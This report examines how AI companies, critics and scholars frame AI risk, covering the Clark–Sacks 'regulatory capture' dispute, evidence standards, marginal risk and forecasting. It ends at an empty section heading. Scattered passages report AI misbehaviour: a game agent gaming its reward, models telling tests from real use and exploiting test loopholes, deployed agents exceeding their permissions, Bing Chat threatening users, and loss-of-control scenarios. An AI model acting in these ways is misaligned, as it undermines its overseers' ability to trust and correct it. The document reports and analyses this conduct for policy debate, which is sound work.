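# Industry influence on how AI risk is framed in research and policy

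## The dispute over who should define AI risk

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They hold most of the first-hand knowledge about these systems, pay for much of the research on them and advise the governments that regulate them. This gives them considerable influence over which AI dangers are treated as real and which as speculative. Critics disagree about how the companies use that influence. Some say they downplay dangers to avoid regulation. Others say they exaggerate dangers because doing so makes their products seem powerful and because strict rules burden smaller rivals most.

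A short exchange in October 2025 captured much of this disagreement. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, had given a talk at a conference in Berkeley, California, and published the text in his newsletter as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He recalled that as a child he mistook shapes in his dark bedroom for creatures, until he turned on the light and saw a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, the light goes on and the creatures are there. He thought the question of whether AI systems are conscious was irrelevant to his case. He cited tests in which Anthropic's newest model showed a jump in signs of "situational awareness", meaning that it sometimes acted as though it knew what it was. He also said that AI tools were already writing parts of the code for their successors, and recalled a boat in a video game at OpenAI in 2016 that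 drove in circles and set itself on fire to collect points instead of finishing the race.

On 14 October David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation in its favour. Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt startups. When he repeated the charge the following August, Fortune (2026) explained that he meant a company frightens the government into strict rules that only it can easily meet, and those rules drive out its competitors.

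Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Anthropic's chief executive replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He wrote that SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols, exempts any company with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. This is relevant to Sacks's claim about harm to startups, but not to his allegation that the fear itself was a tactic.

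### Two charges

Two conflicting accusations recur in the wider dispute. One is that outsiders speculate about dangers that people who work with AI every day know are not real. The other is that AI companies exaggerate the danger for gain.

The complaint about speculation is aimed mostly at existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, described policymakers as tending to dismiss such concerns as overblown and speculative, and approved, for now, of their turning to more urgent problems. Meredith Whittaker, an AI ethicist, went further, calling existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" (quoted in Häggström, *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, 2024).

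*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists ways a technology company benefits from talk of extinction. Its product seems powerful, which attracts investors and recruits. Its executives gain a place alongside regulators, and burdensome rules may lock in its lead. People who want regulation also worry about the industry's influence. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thought President Trump was foolish to say that AI needed no regulation, but still did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

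The dispute between Clark and Sacks fits the charge of exaggeration well but the charge of idle speculation badly, because Clark, who raised the alarm, was the practitioner. That makes it hard to use both charges. If first-hand experience is a reason to believe builders when they call a danger remote, it is also some reason to believe them when they call it near. If profit is a reason to discount their alarm, it is also a reason to discount their reassurance. Clark made this last point himself when he said that some people, whom he did not name, were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public that AI was just a tool.

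Having a motive for a belief does not make the belief false or insincere. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged from long experience of corporate talk that Clark and Amodei meant what they said. He also quoted Liron Shapira, a safety commentator, who agreed that Anthropic's staff were worried. Shapira found the company hypocritical because it was building AI despite that worry, which made it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI.

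A company's conduct might be a better guide than its tone. Sacks proposed a test of this kind in September 2026, when Amodei published an essay asking for slower development at the frontier. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they did not, everyone would know the request was another bid at capture. By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Six weeks matters in a race like this one, but the delay is probably too short to settle the argument, and a company can have several reasons for a delay.

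The exchange of 2025 belongs to a longer run of public events:

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asks AI labs to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months.
- May 2023: The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign a one-sentence warning of extinction from AI.
- February 2025: Governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris turn away from existential risk.
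- October 2025: Clark publishes his essay and Sacks accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering.
- March 2026: Unions, religious groups and safety nonprofits endorse *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), on keeping humans in charge of AI.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei calls for slower development; the heads of three rival labs agree within hours.
- 18 November 2026: Critics of many kinds publish *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a declaration that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".
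- 30 November 2026: Anthropic and OpenAI ask for limits on frontier AI, and Sacks again answers "regulatory capture".

### The parties

These people are hard to sort into sides, even within the AI industry. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) notes that Anthropic was the only major lab to have backed SB 53 when Sacks attacked it. Elon Musk, whose own lab xAI competes with Anthropic, endorsed Sacks with one word, but eleven months later he quoted Amodei's essay and added "Dario is right". Mistral, a French company that lets customers download and modify its models, has a different objection. It told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that it is risky for a handful of companies to decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else. There are also splits inside the firms. VandeHei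 and Allen report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones.

Investors divide along similar lines, often according to their holdings. Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic in October 2025 as "one of the good guys", is a partner in a firm that he said had invested in it. Lee (2025), in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, pointed out that Sacks was a venture capitalist while he held his White House post. Both men therefore had an interest in which risks are treated as real.

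University computer scientists disagree about AI risk as sharply as anyone. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the same line of research. Bengio warns that a generally intelligent system would form its own goals while pursuing those its developers set, and that survival would be the most dangerous of them. LeCun expects general intelligence to take years or decades and holds that a system trained on language alone will never reach it. Brookings, which cites both men, identifies LeCun as chief AI scientist at Meta, a post he held alongside a university chair, so the line between academic and industry opinion is hard to draw.

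Most accounts set scholars of AI ethics against researchers in AI safety. Häggström describes AI ethics as dealing mainly with present systems, on issues such as bias, deepfakes, privacy, copyright and energy use, and AI safety as dealing with what happens once AI can rival humanity for control. The dispute was already some years old when the March 2023 letter brought it into the open. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but a number of ethics researchers objected that it dwelt on speculative risks and passed over harms the industry was already causing. This objection later grew into the claim that such warnings are a distraction. The dispute continued in 2026, when Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, said that Anthropic had always focused too much on future catastrophe and too little on the errors and misuse of current chatbots.

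Bristow and colleagues regard the two camps as stereotypes. They mention ethics scholars who grant that some of the excitement about AI is deserved, and safety researchers who criticize colleagues for dismissing any harm short of extinction. The camps don't always mean the same thing by "existential" either, since some writers on ethics use it for threats to the existence of particular people or communities. Other groups belong to neither camp, including the accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

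The safety nonprofits were close to the AI companies at first but have since moved away from at least one of them. The Center for AI Safety published the extinction warning of May 2023, which Amodei signed, according to CIO Dive. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the center announced that it had signed the statement against his company. The other signatories are not usual allies. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, highlighted Nobel and Turing laureates and the accelerationist who writes as Beff Jezos. The list also includes Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety nonprofit. The signatories share a distrust of Anthropic but do not necessarily agree about how dangerous AI is.

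Funding is also disputed. Ethics scholars complain that safety groups attract more money, and some on the safety side deny it. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser, has spoken of an "AI safety industrial complex". But sceptical institutions receive money too. Meta gives unrestricted donations to Brookings, which discloses this beneath its commentary on existential risk and adds that donations do not influence its authors.

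Governments are also divided over AI risk. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* in September 2026, Sacks said that fear of AI "is becoming a panic". Yet a year earlier the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and California had then passed SB 53. In *Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi (2026) found members of Congress irritated with AI executives for opposite reasons. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, complained to Amodei of "panic-inducing commentary". Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, thought that chief executives were asking the world to put up with harm, and that nobody should trust billionaires to keep the public safe.

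That autumn, Anthropic proposed a draft federal bill that defined a catastrophic AI incident as one causing 50 or more deaths. Critics objected angrily to the number, although Curi notes that California and other states already define AI catastrophe in terms of deaths. One of Anthropic's senior policy officials then walked back parts of the bill.

### Framing and agenda-setting

In the study of politics, framing means presenting an issue so that some of its aspects, causes and remedies stand out over others. If a program for screening job applicants turns down qualified women, its maker may call this "misalignment", which suggests a technical fault for engineers to correct. Calling it discrimination makes it a matter for the courts. Bristow and colleagues object to "misalignment" as a euphemism in such cases.

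Agenda-setting is influence over which issues people consider, as distinct from how they decide them. The international AI meetings of 2023 and 2024 concentrated on safety, but existential risk became a lower priority at the 2025 Paris summit without anyone having to refute it.

Clark's essay tried both to define the problem and to set the agenda. It described an AI system as more like something grown than something made. If that is right, the natural remedy is to watch these systems closely and force their makers to publish what they see. Sacks saw a market full of startups, a view that favours leaving them alone. Clark was more modest about setting the agenda than his critics allowed. He told his audience to spend less time pressing their own scenarios, such as bioweapons or self-improving AI, and more time asking labour groups and religious leaders what worried them. But he also said that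 a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover" for more ambitious measures, which a suspicious reader could take as a plan to exploit one.

"Shadow" and "substantive" are informal labels for this dispute. A shadow, in the sense of Clark's bedroom, is a feared harm that turns out not to be real. A risk is substantive if there are observed cases of the harm, tests that point to it, or a well-supported account of how it would come about. Calling a risk a "shadow" prejudges whether it is real, so this report uses "speculative" from here on, meaning that there is little observed evidence so far and no well-tested account of the mechanism. This term also allows for a risk's status to change, sometimes quickly. In July 2025 Brookings saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. In November 2026 Amodei proposed that companies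 wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, a rule that would make little sense unless models can do a good part of that work.

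## What makes a risk speculative or substantive

Critics who call an AI risk speculative often don't say what they mean. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) puts "speculative and uncertain" first among the objections to that year's warnings of extinction. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) excludes "speculative AI takeover scenarios" from its analysis in a footnote. The word has at least five meanings: nobody has observed the harm yet, the harm is improbable, it is far off, nobody can measure it, or nobody can test for it.

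Each of these can be true while the other four are false. Suppose a phone maker's lab tests show that a third of its new batteries swell after 200 charges, and the phones went on sale last week. No customer has seen a swollen battery, but the harm is likely, close, measured and easy to test for. A fire in one particular house this year is improbable, but house fires are familiar and one could start tonight. Insurers know the rate, and engineers can test what burns. A steel water pipe may be almost certain to rust through, but only in sixty years. Engineers have measured the rate of rusting on older pipes and can reproduce it with salt water.

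Researchers can also test for some risks that they can't fully measure, and vice versa. If a hiring program regularly turns women away, anyone with access can test for it by submitting the same application under a man's name and a woman's, but there is no agreed unit for the humiliation. By contrast, meteorologists have long records of hurricanes, expect several every year and can state the odds, but nobody can stage one to find out what it would do to a city.

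Under the definitions given earlier, whether a risk is speculative or substantive depends on the evidence for the harm and for how it would come about. Being distant or improbable does not make a risk speculative. A meltdown at a nuclear plant, for example, is improbable but still a substantive risk.

### Risk and uncertainty

In his classic treatment of measurability, *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" only for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. He described three ways of arriving at a probability. A gambler can calculate the odds of a die roll from the die's shape. An insurer cannot do this for a fire, but can count past fires in similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has to rely on an estimate, because the decision is too unlike any other for either method to work.

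The difference matters because an insurer can turn a measured risk into a fixed cost. If one house in a thousand burns each year, a company that insures 100,000 houses can expect about 100 fires and set its premiums to match, without knowing which houses will burn. The manufacturer has no such pool of cases. Knight regarded the difference as a matter of degree, since no two houses are quite alike and hardly any decision is wholly unique. He also pointed out that people in business often make estimates without a pool of similar cases, and judge how far to trust them partly by the record of whoever made them. Experts' probabilities for an AI catastrophe are estimates of this sort, and nobody has a record of predicting such catastrophes.

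A harm can be real even if its probability can't be measured. Formal risk analysis, however, multiplies the probability of an event by the loss it would cause, so harms that are easy to count often take precedence, as Kaminski (2023) notes in *Regulating the Risks of AI*. Under the precautionary principle, by contrast, regulators should try to prevent serious harm even while the science is unsettled. Kaminski adds that this approach is more familiar in the United States than people suppose, since American regulators keep new medicines and nuclear reactors out of use until they judge them safe enough.

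### Grounds for calling a risk substantive

Observed cases are the most direct evidence that a risk is substantive, but their absence means little when a technology is new. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, warn of the "Lucretius problem", the writer Nassim Taleb's name for the belief that nothing worse can happen than the worst event on record. The record for AI is also incomplete. According to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the main databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports.

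A capability test can show that a system is able to do something dangerous, but not that anyone will use it that way. Reassuring test results have become harder to trust. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that the most advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

When researchers can't test a whole harm, they can still set out the steps that lead to it. Nuclear engineers work backwards from an accident to its possible causes, and forwards from a fault to its possible outcomes. Ziosi and colleagues give a simplified example for AI, in which criminals use it to collect email addresses at small firms, write malicious software and compose convincing messages. Each step then takes less skill and time, so attacks become more frequent and succeed more often. If an attack has four independent steps that each succeed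 half the time, it succeeds one time in sixteen. AI that makes one of those steps certain to succeed raises this to one in eight. Researchers can check the figure for each step separately. If nobody has checked an important step, the account is still partly conjecture, even if it sounds plausible.

### Marginal risk

All of this evidence can exaggerate the danger of AI if people could already do the same harm without it. Marginal risk is the risk that a technology adds beyond what people could already do. Kapoor and colleagues developed a method for assessing it in open models, which anyone can download and modify. Most of the 25 authors worked at universities and nonprofits, but they included staff of Meta, which publishes open models, and of Hugging Face, which hosts them. The method has six steps, and one of their two worked cases was fake sexual images of real people:

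1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the culprits are mostly individuals and online groups who target public figures or people they know.
2. Find out how much of the harm happens without open models. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and one automated service on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000.
3. List the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a nonprofit coordinates removal across platforms, but the software runs on ordinary devices and has spread widely.
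4. Look for evidence of added risk. Open models let people with no special skill make images of a chosen person, and there were already several documented cases of harm.
5. Judge how easily new defences could contain the added risk. Nobody can recall a model that runs on a phone, but it is feasible to act against versions built for this purpose and against the spread of the images.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. Even if future models have strong safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones already released.

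Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be considerable in one of their two cases. They judged it low in the other, the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use AI too. The low rating applied to the models of early 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools. Kapoor and colleagues also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They considered those six insufficient on their own to show that open models had made society less safe, but did not call them wrong.

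More than two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* still found that most evaluations did not systematically compare models with existing tools. It also cautioned that a comparison at release does not show how much harm will follow, since users can later remove the safeguards through further training.

Whether a risk looks substantive can also depend on the baseline. If each new model only has to be not much riskier than the one before, no single release will look dangerous, but ten releases that each raise the risk of an attack by 10% will together multiply it by about 2.6. A company that compares its model with a rival's latest release may therefore truthfully report a small marginal risk while the total risk keeps rising.

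### "Dark Speculation"

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their six steps, which begin with a named threat, do not account for risks nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues try to fill this gap. Knight's uncertainty concerned events that people could describe but whose odds they could not measure. Carpenter and colleagues argue that with frontier AI, analysts cannot even list the events. They divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined and those known to God alone. They propose continuing to write detailed stories of disaster, which moves events from the last group into the imagined one, and having insurance underwriters put numbers on each story.

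A federal terrorism insurance programme offers a precedent. It requires American insurers to estimate their losses from a precisely described, hypothetical attack on Atlanta. For AI, an agency (a public body, a nonprofit or an insurer) would write one scenario. A separate group of underwriters would estimate its likelihood and cost while tracking real events. The agency would combine these figures into a running estimate of the total risk, publish it with the scenario, and start on the next one.

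If a type of catastrophe is expected to happen λ times a year, with an average loss of ξ each time, the expected loss per year is λξ. Analysts who do no organised speculation may still think of that catastrophe, with probability π, so on average they underestimate the yearly loss by (1 − π)λξ. For example, a disaster that would cost $100 billion and is expected once every 200 years has an expected cost of $500 million a year. An analyst with a one-in-five chance of having thought of it will underestimate that yearly cost by $400 million on average.

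Carpenter and colleagues reach this result by measuring the shortfall against the speculators' own estimate and generously assuming that nobody who skips the exercise could have a better one. They allow for mistakes by the underwriters, but in the basic model these cancel out. Underwriters who shared an exaggerated fear would all err in the same direction, and nothing would correct them unless the catastrophe happened. They consider this problem, and their main safeguard is to separate speculating from underwriting, so that underwriters can look sceptically at a frightening story and give it a very low frequency. They also concede that malicious people could learn from the scenarios, and that an AI system might choose misconduct its overseers had not imagined.

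An underwriter's figure for an unprecedented event is an estimate that is not based on similar cases, so it cannot by itself make a speculative risk substantive. The scenario may be more useful than the figure, because it sets out steps that someone could test.

### Four test cases

Discriminatory hiring software is the clearest case of a substantive risk. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool after finding that it marked down applications containing the word "women's". The mechanism is well understood, since a program trained on past hiring decisions can learn the prejudices behind them. Paired applications that differ only in a trait such as sex can reveal the discrimination. Yet two objections that sceptics often raise against catastrophic risks also apply to this one. Ziosi and colleagues observe that discrimination is hard to estimate clearly, even qualitatively. It is also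 uncertain how much discrimination the software adds, because human recruiters discriminate too. The software might be fairer than the people it replaces, or it might be worse, especially if many employers rely on the same model and all reject the same applicants.

Few people have both the expertise and the wish to use biological weapons, and the worry is that an AI system could remove part of that obstacle by standing in for an expert adviser. In December 2025, Carpenter and colleagues treated such an attack as an imagined event, so the evidence has to come from tests of particular steps. They describe an exercise, published by the research institute RAND in 2024, in which teams playing attackers planned an operation and a language model made little difference to how well they did. The models tested are now far out of date, so the result cannot show how much risk AI adds in late 2026. Kapoor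 and colleagues doubted that information was the main barrier in any case. If they were right, testing the information a model can provide could overstate the danger, and testing how much it helps with practical work would be more informative. The risk is partly substantive, because there is a detailed account of how an attack could happen and several of the steps can be tested.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, had exceeded their permissions in real use. Like the boat in Clark's essay, which collected points instead of finishing the race, these agents pursue the goal they were set in a way their makers did not want. Testers can measure this behaviour by blocking the obvious route to a goal and counting how often an agent gets around the block, although an agent that recognises the test may behave better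 than usual. Employees and ordinary programs also exceed their permissions, so the added risk from agents comes mostly from their speed and number. The behaviour is a substantive risk, but evidence that it happens does not yet show that it will end in catastrophe.

Loss of human control would mean that people could no longer correct or shut down AI systems acting against their interests. Nobody has observed this, and Ziosi and colleagues note that the lack of historical data makes the risk hard to estimate. Accounts of how it might happen usually begin with a system that pursues unintended goals and evades restrictions, which researchers can test for and have partly observed. The later steps, in which the system withstands a determined effort to stop it, are much harder to test safely. Assessing marginal risk also helps little, because no earlier technology could have escaped control in this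 way, so nearly all of the risk would be new. Loss of control is still speculative, but less so than before agents began to exceed their limits, because confirming the first step makes the whole sequence more likely.

### When the ranking flips

Sætra and Danaher propose that both camps in the AI dispute use an ordinary risk matrix, a chart that sorts risks by likelihood and impact. In their example, runaway AI is unlikely but has a very high impact, while bias is extremely likely but has a lower impact. They stress that these placements are hypothetical. Putting numbers on a similar pair shows how much the comparison depends on likelihood.

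As an invented example, suppose hiring software costs 10,000 people $5,000 each in lost wages every year, and a severe AI accident would cost $5 trillion.

| Harm | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Certain | $50 million | $50 million |
| Severe accident, first estimate | 1 in 10,000 | $5 trillion | $500 million |
| Severe accident, chance 100 times lower | 1 in 1,000,000 | $5 trillion | $5 million |

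On the first estimate, the accident is ten times as serious as the biased software. If the true chance of the accident is 100 times lower, it is only a tenth as serious. An error of that size is easy to make when there are no past cases to count.

An uncertain risk doesn't necessarily belong at the bottom of the list. If both estimates of the accident are equally believable, its average expected loss is about $252 million, still five times that of the software. The accident drops to second place only if the higher estimate has less than about a 9% chance of being right. But the chance assigned to that estimate is also a judgement, and Knight would have said that nobody can measure it. The method also fails if a loss is treated as unlimited. Carpenter and colleagues caution that anyone could then make a single imagined event outweigh every benefit of AI.

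Whoever supplies the probability therefore strongly influences the ranking. An adviser can reverse the order of the two harms by persuading a legislator that the probability is one in a million instead of one in ten thousand, even without new evidence about either harm.

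## The argument that academic risk assessments are too speculative for policy

If so much depends on the probability that experts assign to a disaster, an opponent of regulation can attack the probability. Critics of laws on catastrophic AI risk do so in an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Estimates of severe AI risk have no comparable past events behind them, no tested theory and no record of successful forecasts.
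2. Rules that cost a lot or restrict people's freedom need better support than that.
3. Governments should therefore wait for evidence, or deal with harms that someone has already demonstrated.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are leading defenders of the view that academic risk assessments are too speculative for policy, but they don't think governments should simply wait.

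### Three ways to defend a number

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, ask how a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. The usual way is induction from a reference class, a set of similar past cases, such as the house fires an insurer counts. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it, which they consider the main unknowns. They grant that no reference class is perfect, so forecasts of AI extinction differ from other forecasts in degree rather than in kind.

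A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a reliable model. Nobody has seen an asteroid strike that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help to show how big an impact must be to raise enough dust to ruin the world's harvests. The closest equivalent for AI is a set of estimates of how much computing power human-level AI would need. They rely on the assumption that a machine needs about as many calculations as a brain, and on further assumptions about how many a brain performs. Even if these assumptions are right, the estimates don't address loss of control.

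That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor take their evidence from what they consider the best exercise of its kind, a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and forecasting experts spent months trying to persuade each other. Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 were still far apart at the end:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
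|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Forecasting experts | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The written reasons were as speculative as the numbers. One was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't make up for a missing explanation in forecasts of rare events, although it does for some election forecasters. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, but G never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, G's forecast is off on only one question in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point. On the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, G does worse by an average of roughly 0.0001 per question. It would take something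 like 100 million questions to distinguish a gap that small from luck, or about a trillion using the Brier score, another common measure.

Those figures depend on the mix of questions. Suppose both forecasters answer the same thousand questions about events whose chances range evenly from 0 to 1%. About five of the events will happen, whereas G expected ten, which is some evidence that G's forecasts are too high. But this would settle little about AI, because skill at predicting floods or bank failures may not carry over to such a different event.

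Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens. They leave out the reasons why forecasters might estimate too low, because only high estimates are being used to argue for restrictions. That is a defensible way to assign the burden of proof, but it can't establish whether the estimates are too high or too low.

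A product manager at Metaculus, a forecasting website, defended probabilities in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* as a way to track who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept such forecasts for AI's near-term milestones. A reader's comment beneath their essay raises a harder objection. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and the reader asked how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. The claim that nobody can estimate the risk undermines low estimates as well as high ones, so it implies that the danger is unknown and gives no assurance of safety.

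### "AI as Normal Technology"

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor made this critique part of a broader theory in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, with people in control throughout. The theory does not require AI to stop improving, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they warned that readers who had accepted it because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it.

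Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research could show that the true risk is zero. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. No measurement can settle whether there will be a nuclear war in the next decade, so they don't count that risk as speculative. They do consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that an advanced AI acts against the intentions of its developer or user with disastrous results. Their main reason is that organisations test a system on small tasks before trusting it with large ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws on the way, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. They also discuss the boat from Clark's essay, and expect agents built like that to be more useless than dangerous in the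 real world.

The agents that exceeded their permissions in 2026 are evidence against part of this theory. Companies had already deployed them, so early tests evidently do not eliminate all such behaviour. The theory can still hold if developers catch these failures before they entrust agents with anything vital.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that expects AI to start improving itself within years, rejects the category altogether. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) points out that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On Metaculus, the middle half of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%, and two teams of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. Someone who knew the future would put the probability of either catastrophe at 0% or 100%. The paper concedes that the AI case is harder to estimate,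 but only by degree. This seems right, and it is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say about reference classes. The distinction still has some merit because experiments can partly answer whether AI systems evade control, but that is a reason to run the experiments soon.

Their other example is COVID-19. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen contrasted "growthers", who extrapolated from how fast the virus was spreading, with "base-raters", who thought very bad outcomes unlikely because the world seldom changes fast. The growthers were right. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that other alarms proved unfounded, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, and asks only that people not treat deep uncertainty as proof of safety.

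### How much support a costly rule needs

Narayanan and Kapoor defend the second premise on political grounds, arguing that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On their view, a government that bans the release of open models owes everyone who would have built on them a better explanation than a forecaster's hunch. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they say that a rule needs stronger justification if it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses the normal process of lawmaking. They note that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions,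 and encryption became the basis of online banking.

This is a good argument against careless bans, but it covers only one kind of imposition. People who might die in an AI-assisted attack did not consent to that risk either, and they could reasonably reject a policy of doing nothing about it.

Seventeen scholars led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford took a more moderate line in a 2024 appeal, writing that risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". All seventeen and three others published a fuller version in *Science* in July 2025. Bommasani explained the central idea in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025): policy can help produce evidence faster, so that a shortage of it does not paralyse governments. The group wants AI companies to disclose more about how they reduce risks. It also wants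 governments to protect independent researchers who test models in good faith and to encourage outside testing before release. The published results of that testing would state how much time and access the testers had.

Bommasani noted that the standard of evidence depends on the field. Health officials may want randomised trials, while economic policymakers act on forecasts. That weakens the second premise a little, since a government that bases its budget on growth forecasts can't object to forecasts as such. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also accepts several kinds of careful analysis as evidence, because the science of testing AI is immature, and it recommends policies that generate more evidence.

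### Why a lack of evidence may be a reason to act

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that evidence is indispensable but dispute that policymakers should therefore wait for more of it. They argue that the evidence reaching policymakers is biased, partly because companies choose what to release. After Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other researchers could not learn from it. Some harms are also easier to study than others. Developers can readily train a language model not to insult a group of people, but subtler prejudice remains in the words the model associates with them. A clean safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the one that killed its crew.

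The makeup of the research community matters too, because its members are wealthier than most people and more likely to gain from new technology. Casper and colleagues cite a study of 100 prominent machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019, which discussed performance far more than ethics or the rights of users. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023.

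Some evidence may never exist unless the law requires companies to produce it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that if an engineer reports a design fault by email, an opposing lawyer can use the email in court. A company that follows such advice has less evidence to give a regulator who asks for it.

They therefore separate rules about what developers may do with AI from "process" rules about how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is the first kind of rule and a required nutrition label is the second. Weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to require a label sooner, because the label provides information. They propose fifteen process rules for AI, including a register of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had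 fully adopted nine of the fifteen and the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute.

Opponents say that such rules are burdensome and lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that major developers have already promised to do much of what the rules require, and that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded lawmakers. They call the burden of some misdirected paperwork practically negligible, which is probably true of a register but less obviously true of all fifteen rules together.

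A more serious limit of process rules is that they can't help in time if the first clear evidence is the disaster itself, a possibility that Narayanan and Kapoor admit at the start of their 2024 essay. Their answer is resilience, meaning defences that are useful whatever AI does, such as email filters and checks on orders of synthetic DNA. This is a sensible policy, but it only works if it is funded beforehand. In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that AI might upset the balance between cyberattackers and defenders, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and that the US government had done little to prepare.

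### The tobacco comparison

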